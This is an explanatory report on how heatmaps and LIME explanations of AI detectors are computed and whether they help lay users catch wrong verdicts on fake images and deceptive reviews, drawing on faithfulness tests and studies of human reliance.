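# Do heatmaps and LIME explanations help non-experts check AI outputs?

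## How heatmaps and LIME explanations are made, and how their help is measured

An AI detector is a classifier that labels an item, such as a photograph as real or fake or a hotel review as honest or deceptive, usually with a score. The calculation behind the label is too large for any user to follow, so explainable AI researchers build methods that add a short explanation to each label. For images, the explanation is often a heatmap (or saliency map), a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that the method rates as most important to the classifier's output. For text, it is often a set of highlighted words, and a well-known method for choosing them is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Researchers hope that seeing the basis for a label helps people tell whether it is right. This matters most for lay users, who have no training in machine learning or in the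 task they are judging.

A reader might run a news photo through a fake-image detector and see "fake, 92%" with a red patch over the person's mouth. She might conclude that something is wrong with the mouth, that the detector found a trace of editing there, or simply that the verdict has a reason behind it and deserves more belief. Which of these conclusions the patch supports depends on how the tool computed it.

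### From feature maps to a red patch

Heatmaps of this kind start from a convolutional neural network, an image classifier that passes a picture through successive layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture and low elsewhere. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) worked with networks that compute a class score from these maps. To get the score for a class, the network adds up the cells in each feature map, multiplies each total by a weight it learned for that class, and sums the results.

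Since the calculation consists only of multiplying and adding, one can do it in a different order. Multiply each map by its weight first, then add the maps together cell by cell, and the result is a grid whose cells add up to the class score. Zhou and colleagues named this grid the class activation map, or CAM:

M(x, y) = w₁·f₁(x, y) + w₂·f₂(x, y) + …

Here fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and wₖ is that map's weight for the class. The heatmap is M, enlarged to the size of the photo and coloured. Each class has its own heatmap. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. A detector with separate scores for "fake" and "real" could also produce a second map for the reader's photo, showing what counted towards "real", but most readers will never see it.

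CAM requires a network that ends in exactly this way. To use it on standard classifiers, Zhou and colleagues had to remove their final layers and retrain them, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that requirement. Their method leaves the network as it is and obtains the weights from gradients. A gradient in this setting is a number for one cell of one feature map, and it gives the rate at which the class score would change if the value in that cell went up slightly. The procedure has four steps:

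1. Compute the gradient of the class score for every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map. The average is that map's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps cell by cell, and replace every negative result with zero.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photo and lay it over the picture in colour.

In symbols, with y the class score, Aₖ the k-th feature map and Z the number of cells in it:

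αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ )

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. On the networks Zhou and colleagues used, the averaged gradients serve as the learned weights, so CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM.

For example, suppose the last layer has only two feature maps of four cells each, and the mouth is in the bottom right cell. The gradients of the "fake" score for map 1 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.5. For map 2, they are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average −0.2.

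| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right (mouth) | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The mouth turns red, but the top left cell stays blank, although it held evidence against "fake". Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other categories, and because the maps located objects less well when those values were kept. As a result, someone checking a verdict cannot tell from the heatmap whether a blank region did not matter or was evidence that the photo was real.

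The map is also coarse. For the networks in the Grad-CAM paper, it had 14 by 14 cells, or 196 numbers for the whole photograph. The red patch has a soft outline only because the map is enlarged to fit the photograph. A patch "over the mouth" may well include the chin and part of a cheek. The map doesn't show which feature of the region raised the score, either. It could be the shape of the teeth, a blur, or a texture that no human would notice.

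### LIME: questioning the classifier with altered copies

Heatmaps of the CAM family require access to the network's internals, while LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran the classifier on many altered copies of the same item, then fitted a simple model to the outputs. This model, called a local surrogate, approximates the classifier's behavior near that item.

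LIME first divides the item into parts that a person can recognise, using words for text and superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels) for images. It then makes copies of the item with random selections of parts switched off, by deleting words or greying out superpixels, and records the classifier's score for each copy. Copies closer to the original get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the scores, using these weights. The model gives each part one number, its contribution to the score, and only a handful of parts may have a nonzero number.

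Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises 𝓛(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The classifier is f, the item is x, and G is the family of simple models. The term 𝓛 measures how badly a simple model g imitates f around x. It is the sum, over all altered copies of x, of the squared difference between the two models' scores, with each copy weighted by its closeness to x. This weight is πₓ = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the LIME paper, it is infinite for any model that uses more than K words or patches, which puts a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

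For example, a detector of deceptive reviews might give the five-word review "We absolutely loved this hotel" a score of 0.90 for "deceptive". The squared distance here is the number of deleted words, and σ² is 2.

| Copy | Score for "deceptive" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| We absolutely loved this hotel | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| We loved this hotel | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| We absolutely this hotel | 0.70 | 0.61 |
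| absolutely loved this hotel | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| We absolutely loved hotel | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| We absolutely loved this | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| We this | 0.30 | 0.22 |

A linear model fits these scores exactly. It starts at 0.30 and adds 0.35 if "absolutely" is present, 0.20 for "loved", 0.05 for "hotel" and nothing for "We" or "this". With a limit of two words, LIME keeps "absolutely" at about 0.35 and "loved" at about 0.20. The interface colours those two words and doesn't show the small effect of "hotel".

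Real classifiers are seldom this simple. If this one reacted only to the pair "absolutely loved" and to neither word alone, a linear model could not express that and would divide the credit between the two words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that where a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the item, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They also gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". Superpixels cannot explain that label, because the tone is everywhere and greying out one patch hardly changes it. A photo detector that responds to some quality of the whole picture would have the same problem, but the reader would still see coloured patches.

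Repeated runs of LIME can also give different explanations of the same verdict. A five-word text has only 32 possible copies, so all of them can be tried. A 200-word review has 2²⁰⁰, so LIME draws a random sample, and another sample may favour other words. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on the same item and recorded the top three features each time. On artificial data, where they knew which features mattered around each point, the selection varied between runs. For several points, LIME mostly picked features that mattered to the data as a whole and missed the local ones. When they drew the copies ten times closer to one of these points, LIME picked the right local features. The closeness setting can therefore change the explanation, and the reader doesn't choose it.

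Results on real data were mixed. For a classifier with 92% test accuracy that sorted newsgroup posts into electronics and cryptography, LIME chose the same sensible words for one post in every run, including "crypto". For another post, the chosen words were mostly uninformative. On criminal risk scores, Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same features each time. Instability therefore depends on the item and the classifier, and a user who sees only one run cannot tell whether the explanation is stable. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) collected the many modified versions of LIME that try to fix this and related faults. They point out that when an explanation is unstable, its reader cannot tell whether LIME or the classifier is at fault. Grad-CAM has no random sampling step, so it gives the same map for the same network and photo.

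### What the patch leaves open

An explanation is faithful if it shows what actually drove the classifier's output. Researchers test this separately, for instance by masking regions and watching the score. Even a faithful explanation only lets the reader conclude that something in the mouth region pushed the score towards "fake", not that the mouth is fake. Both methods take the classifier's score as given and distribute it over the picture or the text. Neither compares the verdict with the truth, so both will explain a wrong verdict as readily as a right one.

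The explanation of a wrong verdict can look reasonable. Selvaraju and colleagues collected pictures that a network had misclassified, drew heatmaps for the wrong answers, and found that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". When a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME marked the fretboard. They thought such an explanation enhances trust even when the top answer is wrong, since it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That is a fair point for an engineer deciding whether a network is broadly sound, but it can mislead a reader checking one photograph, because a sensible-looking patch gives her a reason to believe a wrong verdict.

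She can use her own knowledge to judge the explanation. If the red patch covers a caption or an empty corner of the sky, she has reason to doubt the verdict. If it covers the mouth, she knows where to look, but whether looking helps depends on what an untrained person can see there and how much effort the check takes. Explanations could help lay users in this way, but finding out how often they do requires experiments with people.

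### What the first user studies tested

The 2016 LIME paper contains three studies with human participants and several with simulated ones. Readers often take it as evidence that explanations help people decide when to believe a classifier, but the simulated studies can't show this directly.

In the first human study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between two classifiers that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned from newsgroup posts full of accidental clues, such as header words and the names of frequent posters. The researchers had removed many of these clues from the other's training data. The flawed classifier scored higher on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new set of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). The 100 workers in each condition saw six documents,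 with up to six highlighted words each, from both classifiers side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Most workers picked the better classifier with every explanation method, and they did best with LIME and a procedure that selects a varied set of documents.

In the second study, workers repaired the flawed classifier by marking words it should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words, and new workers continued from the retrained version, for three rounds in total. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the web pages rose. None of the workers were machine learning experts. They only needed to know enough about religion to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

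In the third and most famous study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers chose these students because the task requires some idea of what a spurious correlation is, so the result does not carry over to lay users.

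All three studies concern a classifier as a whole, including which one to deploy, how to improve it, and whether to trust it in general. The reader with the photo must instead accept or reject a single verdict from a tool that somebody else chose. The paper also tests trust in single predictions, but only with simulated users. Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the features "untrustworthy" and assumed that users would recognise them. A simulated user rejected a prediction if the surrogate's answer changed when the untrustworthy features in the explanation were removed. LIME beat the competing methods on this test. But the test assumes that users can recognise a bad reason on sight, which is the skill in doubt with lay users. It also measured whether a prediction depended on untrustworthy features rather than whether it was wrong, and a detector can reach the right answer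 using bad features.

The Grad-CAM paper has a comparable gap, since no worker in its study saw a wrong answer. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 Mechanical Turk workers explanations from a stronger and a weaker network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The stronger network scored 1.27 on average with their visualisation and 1.00 with an older one. They used only images that both networks classified correctly, which was sound design for their question because it separated the effect of the visualisation from that of the answer.

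### Trust, reliance and the hundred photographs

Later experiments showed people correct and incorrect AI verdicts and recorded what they did. These studies distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust is the belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance is whether a person follows or rejects its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts her bank adviser but follows the recommendation because she decides it is still her best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace counting people's decisions.

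Suppose a detector judges whether photographs are real or fake, and is right on 80 of 100. Ana and Ben each see all 100 verdicts and give their own final answers. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong verdict gives the right answer. Ana follows 90% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones. Ben follows 95% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
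|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Right verdicts rejected: under-reliance | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong verdicts followed: over-reliance | 12 | 16 |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case, and someone who always did so would score 100. Ana and Ben got the same score in different ways. Ana caught eight of the detector's errors and Ben caught four, but Ana also rejected four more right verdicts than Ben did. Both scored the same as someone who accepted every verdict without checking.

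In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) express final accuracy as the share of advice correctly followed plus the share correctly overridden. This is 72 + 8 for Ana and 76 + 4 for Ben. Both total 80, so accuracy alone doesn't show how they differ. People with the same rate of following advice can also differ in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) showed this with an AI that is right 66.7% of the time. People who follow it 66.7% of the time can get anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct, depending on which advice they reject.

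Trust calibration, a third matter, is the match between how much people trust a system and how accurate it is. Ben's trust is perfectly calibrated if he believes that the detector is right about four times in five, yet he still accepted 16 of its 20 errors. Knowing how often a tool fails helps people decide whether to use it at all, but it does not show them which photographs the tool got wrong. An explanation might, at least where errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues note that if errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI, so people gain nothing by looking at single cases.

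The table also leaves out what Ana and Ben would have answered by themselves. Ana followed 72 right verdicts, but she may have already reached 60 of them before seeing any advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer first, then show them the advice and ask again. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and report two rates: how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, whether or not the switch is an improvement. Schoeffer and colleagues object to two-step designs in general, because many people at work never form a judgement before seeing the AI's,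 and those who have committed to an answer may cling to it. A one-step design, which shows the advice from the start, is closer to the situation of a reader who opens a photo with the verdict already printed on it.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. Suppose a third person in the example, Cleo, follows 90% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones, and so gets 72 + 4 = 76 correct. Most of her mistakes, 16 out of 24, come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Yet she would have scored 80 if she had accepted everything, which looks like under-reliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by splitting the loss into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the other from failing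 to distinguish cases where the AI's judgment is better from cases where the person's is. Cleo's loss is mostly of the second kind, and urging her to be more sceptical of every verdict would lower her score.

Their framework also implies a limit on what any explanation can achieve. A perfectly rational judge who has the photo and the verdict gains nothing from a heatmap, because the heatmap is computed from things she already has. This judge is an idealisation who would have to know a great deal about how the detector behaves. Still, it follows that a heatmap is an aid to attention and understanding, so its value has to be judged by what people do with it.

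Experiments have to report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because explanations can raise the overall score without helping anyone tell the two apart. If users follow 80% of all verdicts, right and wrong alike, they get 64 + 4 = 68 of the hundred photographs correct. If a heatmap only makes every verdict more persuasive, so that they follow 95%, their score rises to 76 + 1 = 77. An experiment that reported only overall accuracy would record a gain of nine points, even though users now accept 19 of the detector's 20 errors, up from 16.

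Studies differ in which measures they report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments chosen for measuring appropriate reliance in some objective way. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance, though about ten used the two-step rates instead. Separating trials where the AI was wrong from trials where it was right can show whether a gain in appropriate reliance comes from catching more AI errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

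## What the heatmap of an AI-image detector shows

How useful a heatmap is for understanding a verdict depends first on whether the coloured region influenced that verdict. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov et al., 2026) tested this with photos that buyers attach to reviews on an online marketplace. Platforms approve refunds based on such photos, so some buyers have a reason to fake them, and a moderator who rejects a photo may have to defend the decision on appeal. The researchers built a detector for AI-generated photos and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for its verdicts.

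### A near-perfect score from file formats

Of their 186,527 images, 169,751 were real photos from public reviews and 16,776 were fakes from ten image generators. No product appeared in both the training and the test images. The researchers scored detectors by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It equals 1 if every fake gets a higher score than every real photo. Random guessing would get about 0.09, because 9% of the test images were fake. The strongest detector reached 0.9999.

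Kuturin and colleagues took this as a warning sign. The service that hosted the real photos had saved them as WebP, while the fakes were JPEGs. Both formats shrink files by discarding fine detail, and each leaves different faint traces in the pixels, so a detector could sort the images by format without picking up any sign of AI generation. When the researchers converted the fakes in the test set to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The same conversion moved the scores of five public detectors by at most 0.07, which suggests that it does not erase the evidence of generation. The comparison can't show much more than that, because those detectors already did poorly on these photos.

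To fix this, the researchers converted the fakes in the training set to WebP as well. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted test images, but it caught only 24.7% of fakes in their original format and gave half of those fakes a fake probability of 0.0004 or less. The real photos had passed through the hosting service's converter and the fakes through the researchers' own, and the detector had learned to distinguish the two converters' output. In a hand check of a few dozen files, it labeled everything from the researchers' converter as fake, including real photographs.

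Putting both classes through the same final conversion worked much better. The final detector scored 0.892 on files in their original formats. But when the researchers saved 3,000 test images in eight different ways, the detector's label switched between "real" and "fake" at least once for 33% of them.

Other detectors have the same weakness. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) pointed out that common training collections store real images as JPEG and generated ones as PNG, a format that loses no detail. They tested a detector trained on such a collection with uncompressed real photos of faces. It correctly classified 80.45% of them as real, compared with 94.84% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. These photos contained no traces of generation for the compression to destroy, so the detector must have treated compression as a sign of a real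 photo.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) produced the effect on purpose in *BIAS-ID*. They trained one detector on compressed real images and uncompressed fakes. Compressing a fake then lowered its fake probability by 0.57 on average across compression levels. When they swapped the training formats, compressing a real image raised its fake probability by 0.62. They also tested six published detectors for bias from compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and found that none was completely unbiased. This matters to anyone checking a news photo because social media platforms often recompress uploaded images.

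### Why a heatmap would not have exposed the shortcut

When a detector relies on a shortcut such as compression traces, its heatmap is what Kuturin and colleagues call "a faithful map of the wrong cause". Such a heatmap could have looked quite convincing beside one of the original detector's verdicts, because compression leaves traces throughout a picture, including on the objects a moderator cares about. If the heatmap marked the lid of a jar in red, the moderator might conclude that the lid looked artificial, when the detector had responded to JPEG traces there.

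Developers can make the same mistake. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection*, a 2026 paper, uses Grad-CAM and LIME to check that its detector relies on relevant parts of the face and not on shortcuts such as compression artefacts. But compressed photos have artefacts on the face too, so a highlighted patch there doesn't show whether the detector is using facial features or the artefacts.

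Researchers have known since at least 2018 that a heatmap's appearance is a poor guide to whether it explains the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers and redrew the heatmaps. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains its learned behaviour should change. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that there was no real connection between pictures and categories to learn. Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods that produce finer detail, failed. Their maps barely changed when the weights were random, and Guided Backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the picture when the labels were shuffled.

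Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a classifier. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird", and they warned that viewers who accept it as one risk confirmation bias. Their checks can rule a method out, but passing them shows only that the map depends on what the network learned. To find out whether the highlighted region affected a particular verdict, one has to change the picture and see whether the verdict changes.

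### Deleting the highlighted region

A deletion test does this in steps. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which ranks the pixels by their heatmap value, replaces the top 10% with the image's average colour, records the detector's confidence, then repeats this with the top 20%, and so on. If the heatmap ranks the pixels that mattered most to the detector highest, the confidence should fall early. Kuturin and colleagues blurred the regions instead of filling them with a colour, and recorded the raw score that the detector computes before converting it to a probability.

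Blurring almost any part of a fake may lower its score, so a drop means little without a comparison. Suppose a photo has a raw score of 4.0, which falls to 0 when the whole picture is blurred:

| Share of the picture blurred | Score, following the heatmap | Score, following a random map |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The average drop, known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is 2.8 with the heatmap and 2.0 with the random map. These are 0.7 and 0.5 of the full drop of 4.0, so the heatmap has an advantage of 0.2.

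Kuturin and colleagues used three trivial control maps, made without running the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre of the picture, and an edge map. A method passed the deletion test if the 95% interval around its average advantage over the random map was entirely above zero.

They ran the test on 200 photos in which an AI tool had changed one region and on 60 fully generated images. Apart from the random map, there were seventeen maps, and these are some of their advantages, with 95% intervals:

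| Map | Edited photos | Fully generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | 0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |
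| Centre blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge map | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

Twelve of the seventeen maps passed on edited photos and eight on fully generated ones. The top two, occlusion and RISE, are perturbation methods, which alter the picture many times and measure how the detector's score changes. Occlusion blurs one patch at a time, and RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the detector's score for the masked picture. Attention rollout, in third place, combines weights from inside the network. Fifteen of the seventeen maps came from real explanation methods, and the other two were the centre blob and the edge map. On edited photos, the only explanation methods that failed were the three gradient-CAM variants (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM). On fully generated images, blurring what Grad-CAM highlighted moved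 the score less than blurring random regions did.

This result counts against Grad-CAM, a popular kind of heatmap, but it may not hold for every detector. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and this detector uses a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Adapting the method involves choices, such as which layer to use, that change the map considerably. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) also reports much better results for Grad-CAM under some conditions. Across 20 image generators, Grad-CAM's faithfulness rose with the detector's ability to recognise each generator's fakes (a correlation of 0.94). Where the detector could not recognise the fakes, the highlighted regions were unrelated to those that affected the score.

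Kuturin and colleagues similarly found that the heatmaps' performance depended on the detector. In an earlier test, they used the detector from their failed repair, which called 96 of 100 edited photos real. No heatmap beat the random one on those photos, because the detector gave them almost no "fake" score to explain.

Blurring the regions may also favour occlusion, which makes its own maps by blurring. When the researchers filled the regions with average colour instead, again on the detector from the failed repair, the average advantage of their own region-based methods went from negative to positive, although none of these differences was statistically clear. They didn't repeat this check on the final detector.

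They also measured how well each map overlapped with the region the editing tool had to change. On a scale where 1 is perfect, occlusion scored 0.256 and the centre blob scored 0.462, close to the best real method's 0.466. The blob did well because many edits sit near the middle of the picture. Someone judging the maps by whether they landed on the edited object would have preferred the blob to occlusion, even though the blob contains no information about the detector. The final detector also flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photos, so a moderator would have seen the verdict "real" for most of them.

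### Images with no fake region

A heatmap can point to the changed part of an edited photo, but every pixel of a fully generated image is synthetic, and the evidence may not be in any one place. Kuturin and colleagues describe this evidence as a texture statistic spread over the whole frame. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that one detector flagged 91% of real photos as fake after they had passed through a generator's autoencoder, the component that compresses and rebuilds images, compared with 1% of untouched photos.

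A heatmap will still show a red patch in such a case, because software commonly rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the values in a map run only from 0.50 to 0.52, the region at 0.52 turns bright red. A red patch over the mouth may then mean that the mouth contributed only slightly more than the forehead. The evidence isn't perfectly even, since at least one map beat the random one on generated images. But a viewer can't tell from the colours whether the red region contributed nearly everything or barely more than its surroundings.

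### LIME on manipulated faces

Face manipulation suits heatmaps better, because the software alters a limited area. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, compared five methods on a detector of manipulated faces, using 1,270 video frames for each of four kinds of manipulation. They divided each frame into superpixels and took the ones that a method rated most important. They then added faint noise to those superpixels, chosen to push the detector towards "real", and measured how many fakes it still caught. A lower figure means that the method had found more influential regions. With the top three superpixels altered, the detector's accuracy was:

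| | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% |
| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |

LIME did best on three of the four manipulations and came a close second to SHAP on FaceSwap. RISE, which did best in the marketplace test on edited photos, came last on three. Kuturin and colleagues had left LIME out because it requires so much computation, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these methods is better.

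The test may also have favoured LIME, which rated the same superpixels that the researchers then altered, while they had to average the other methods' scores over those superpixels. SOBOL did best overall on an older test, which uses explanations of the real version of each picture. Tsigos and colleagues included no random or centred map either, so their figures don't show how far accuracy would have fallen if they had altered three superpixels without using an explanation.

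They used faint noise because blurring or masking part of a face creates a picture unlike anything in the detector's training data. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) explains that the score may then have changed because the region mattered or because the picture was unfamiliar to the detector. The same doubt applies to the blurring in the marketplace study and to LIME itself, which greys out superpixels. The 2025 paper replaced the grey patches with pieces of a nearly identical copy that the detector classified as real. This improved LIME's results on all four manipulations, and the modified version ranked first.

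### Faithful maps and useful maps

Kuturin and colleagues treat beating a random map as a minimum requirement. A method that does so has passed only one test, which used one way of deleting regions, and failing the test does not show that a map is uninformative. They would display their best map "as a localiser, not an explanation".

A map's faithfulness depends only on the map and the detector, but its usefulness also depends on the person looking at it. A perfectly faithful map of the original detector would have marked JPEG traces, which a moderator can't see and which don't show whether a buyer faked the photo. An unfaithful map might still help by accident. For example, a blob in the centre of the picture could lead someone to look closely at an edited product and notice a warped label. The researchers ran no study with moderators, so nobody knows whether any of the seventeen maps would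 have improved a moderator's decisions.

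## Class activation maps shown to people judging synthetic faces

In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023), about 1,560 online participants judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with and without help from an AI detector. They did slightly better when they saw the detector's decision, but no better when they saw a heatmap, either alone or with the decision.

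### Eighteen faces alone, eighteen with help

The main experiment had 1,260 participants from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant judged 36 faces, one at a time. A third of the faces were real photographs, and the rest came from six generators dating from 2017 to 2021: ProGAN, StarGANv2 and four versions of StyleGAN. These are all generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones.

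After each answer, participants had to draw on the picture to mark the regions that led them to that answer. They spent at least ten seconds on every face and never learned whether they were right.

For the first 18 faces they had no help. For the other 18 they saw one of three displays:

- the decision alone, as a sentence above the face such as "AI predicts image to be: Synthetic (Fake)"
- the detector's class activation map (CAM) alone, with red for the regions that counted most and blue for those that counted least
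- the decision and the CAM together

The help came from one of two kinds of detector, so there were six groups of 210 people. Every face appeared once in each group, so no group had an easier set.

Boyd and colleagues had ten trained copies of each detector, and they showed the CAM as an animated loop that blended from one copy's map to the next over ten seconds. They don't explain how ten copies produced a single decision, so some of the maps may have come from copies that disagreed with it. Participants who saw only the CAM also couldn't tell whether a red mouth was evidence that the face was synthetic or real, because each class has its own map.

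### A detector trained on human annotations

The same researchers had built the detectors for an earlier project, described in *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023). They showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to say which was which and to mark the regions that supported their answer. For each face, the researchers averaged the marks of everyone who had answered correctly to make a human saliency map, which shows where people saw the evidence.

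They then trained the same type of network in two ways on the same 1,821 images. The traditional detector learned only from the labels "real" and "synthetic". The human-guided detector also had to keep its CAM close to the human map:

loss = ½ · (classification loss) + ½ · (distance between its CAM and the human map)

Training adjusts a network to make its loss small, so this one had a reason to use the regions that people had marked.

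Neither detector performed well. The training fakes came from StyleGAN2 and from an older method that assembles faces from parts of photographs, so most of the generators in the test were new to both detectors. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random synthetic face gets a higher "synthetic" score than a random real one. The traditional detector reached 0.511 and the human-guided one 0.633, where guessing gives 0.5. In the experiment with people, Boyd and colleagues put the detectors' accuracy at about 50% and 60%.

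Detectors have improved a great deal since then. *GenShield* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.93% on a benchmark that includes ProGAN and StyleGAN images, although *VendorBench-100* (2026) still describes generalisation to unseen generators as the central open problem. Researchers have also revised the human-guided method. Hrvatič, Peer and colleagues (2026) found in *I-SPAI* that the CYBORG loss brought only limited gains for detectors of manipulated faces, and that training a network to predict where people would see flaws helped more consistently.

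### Accuracy with each display

Without help, participants correctly identified 65.7% of the real faces and 51.9% of the synthetic ones, or about 56% overall. They caught 94% of the faces generated by ProGAN and 90% of those by StarGANv2, but only about a quarter of those by StyleGAN2 and its variant StyleGAN2-ADA. They judged faces from these last two generators to be real more often than they did actual photographs.

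Boyd and colleagues compared each person's accuracy with and without help. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the help made no difference.

| Display | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No help | about 56% | |
| CAM alone | about 56% | 0.315 |
| Decision and CAM | about 56% | 0.369 |
| Decision alone | 59% | 0.011 |
| Decision alone, human-guided detector | 61% | |

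All of these scores are low. Since two thirds of the faces were synthetic, someone who answered "synthetic" every time would have scored 67%.

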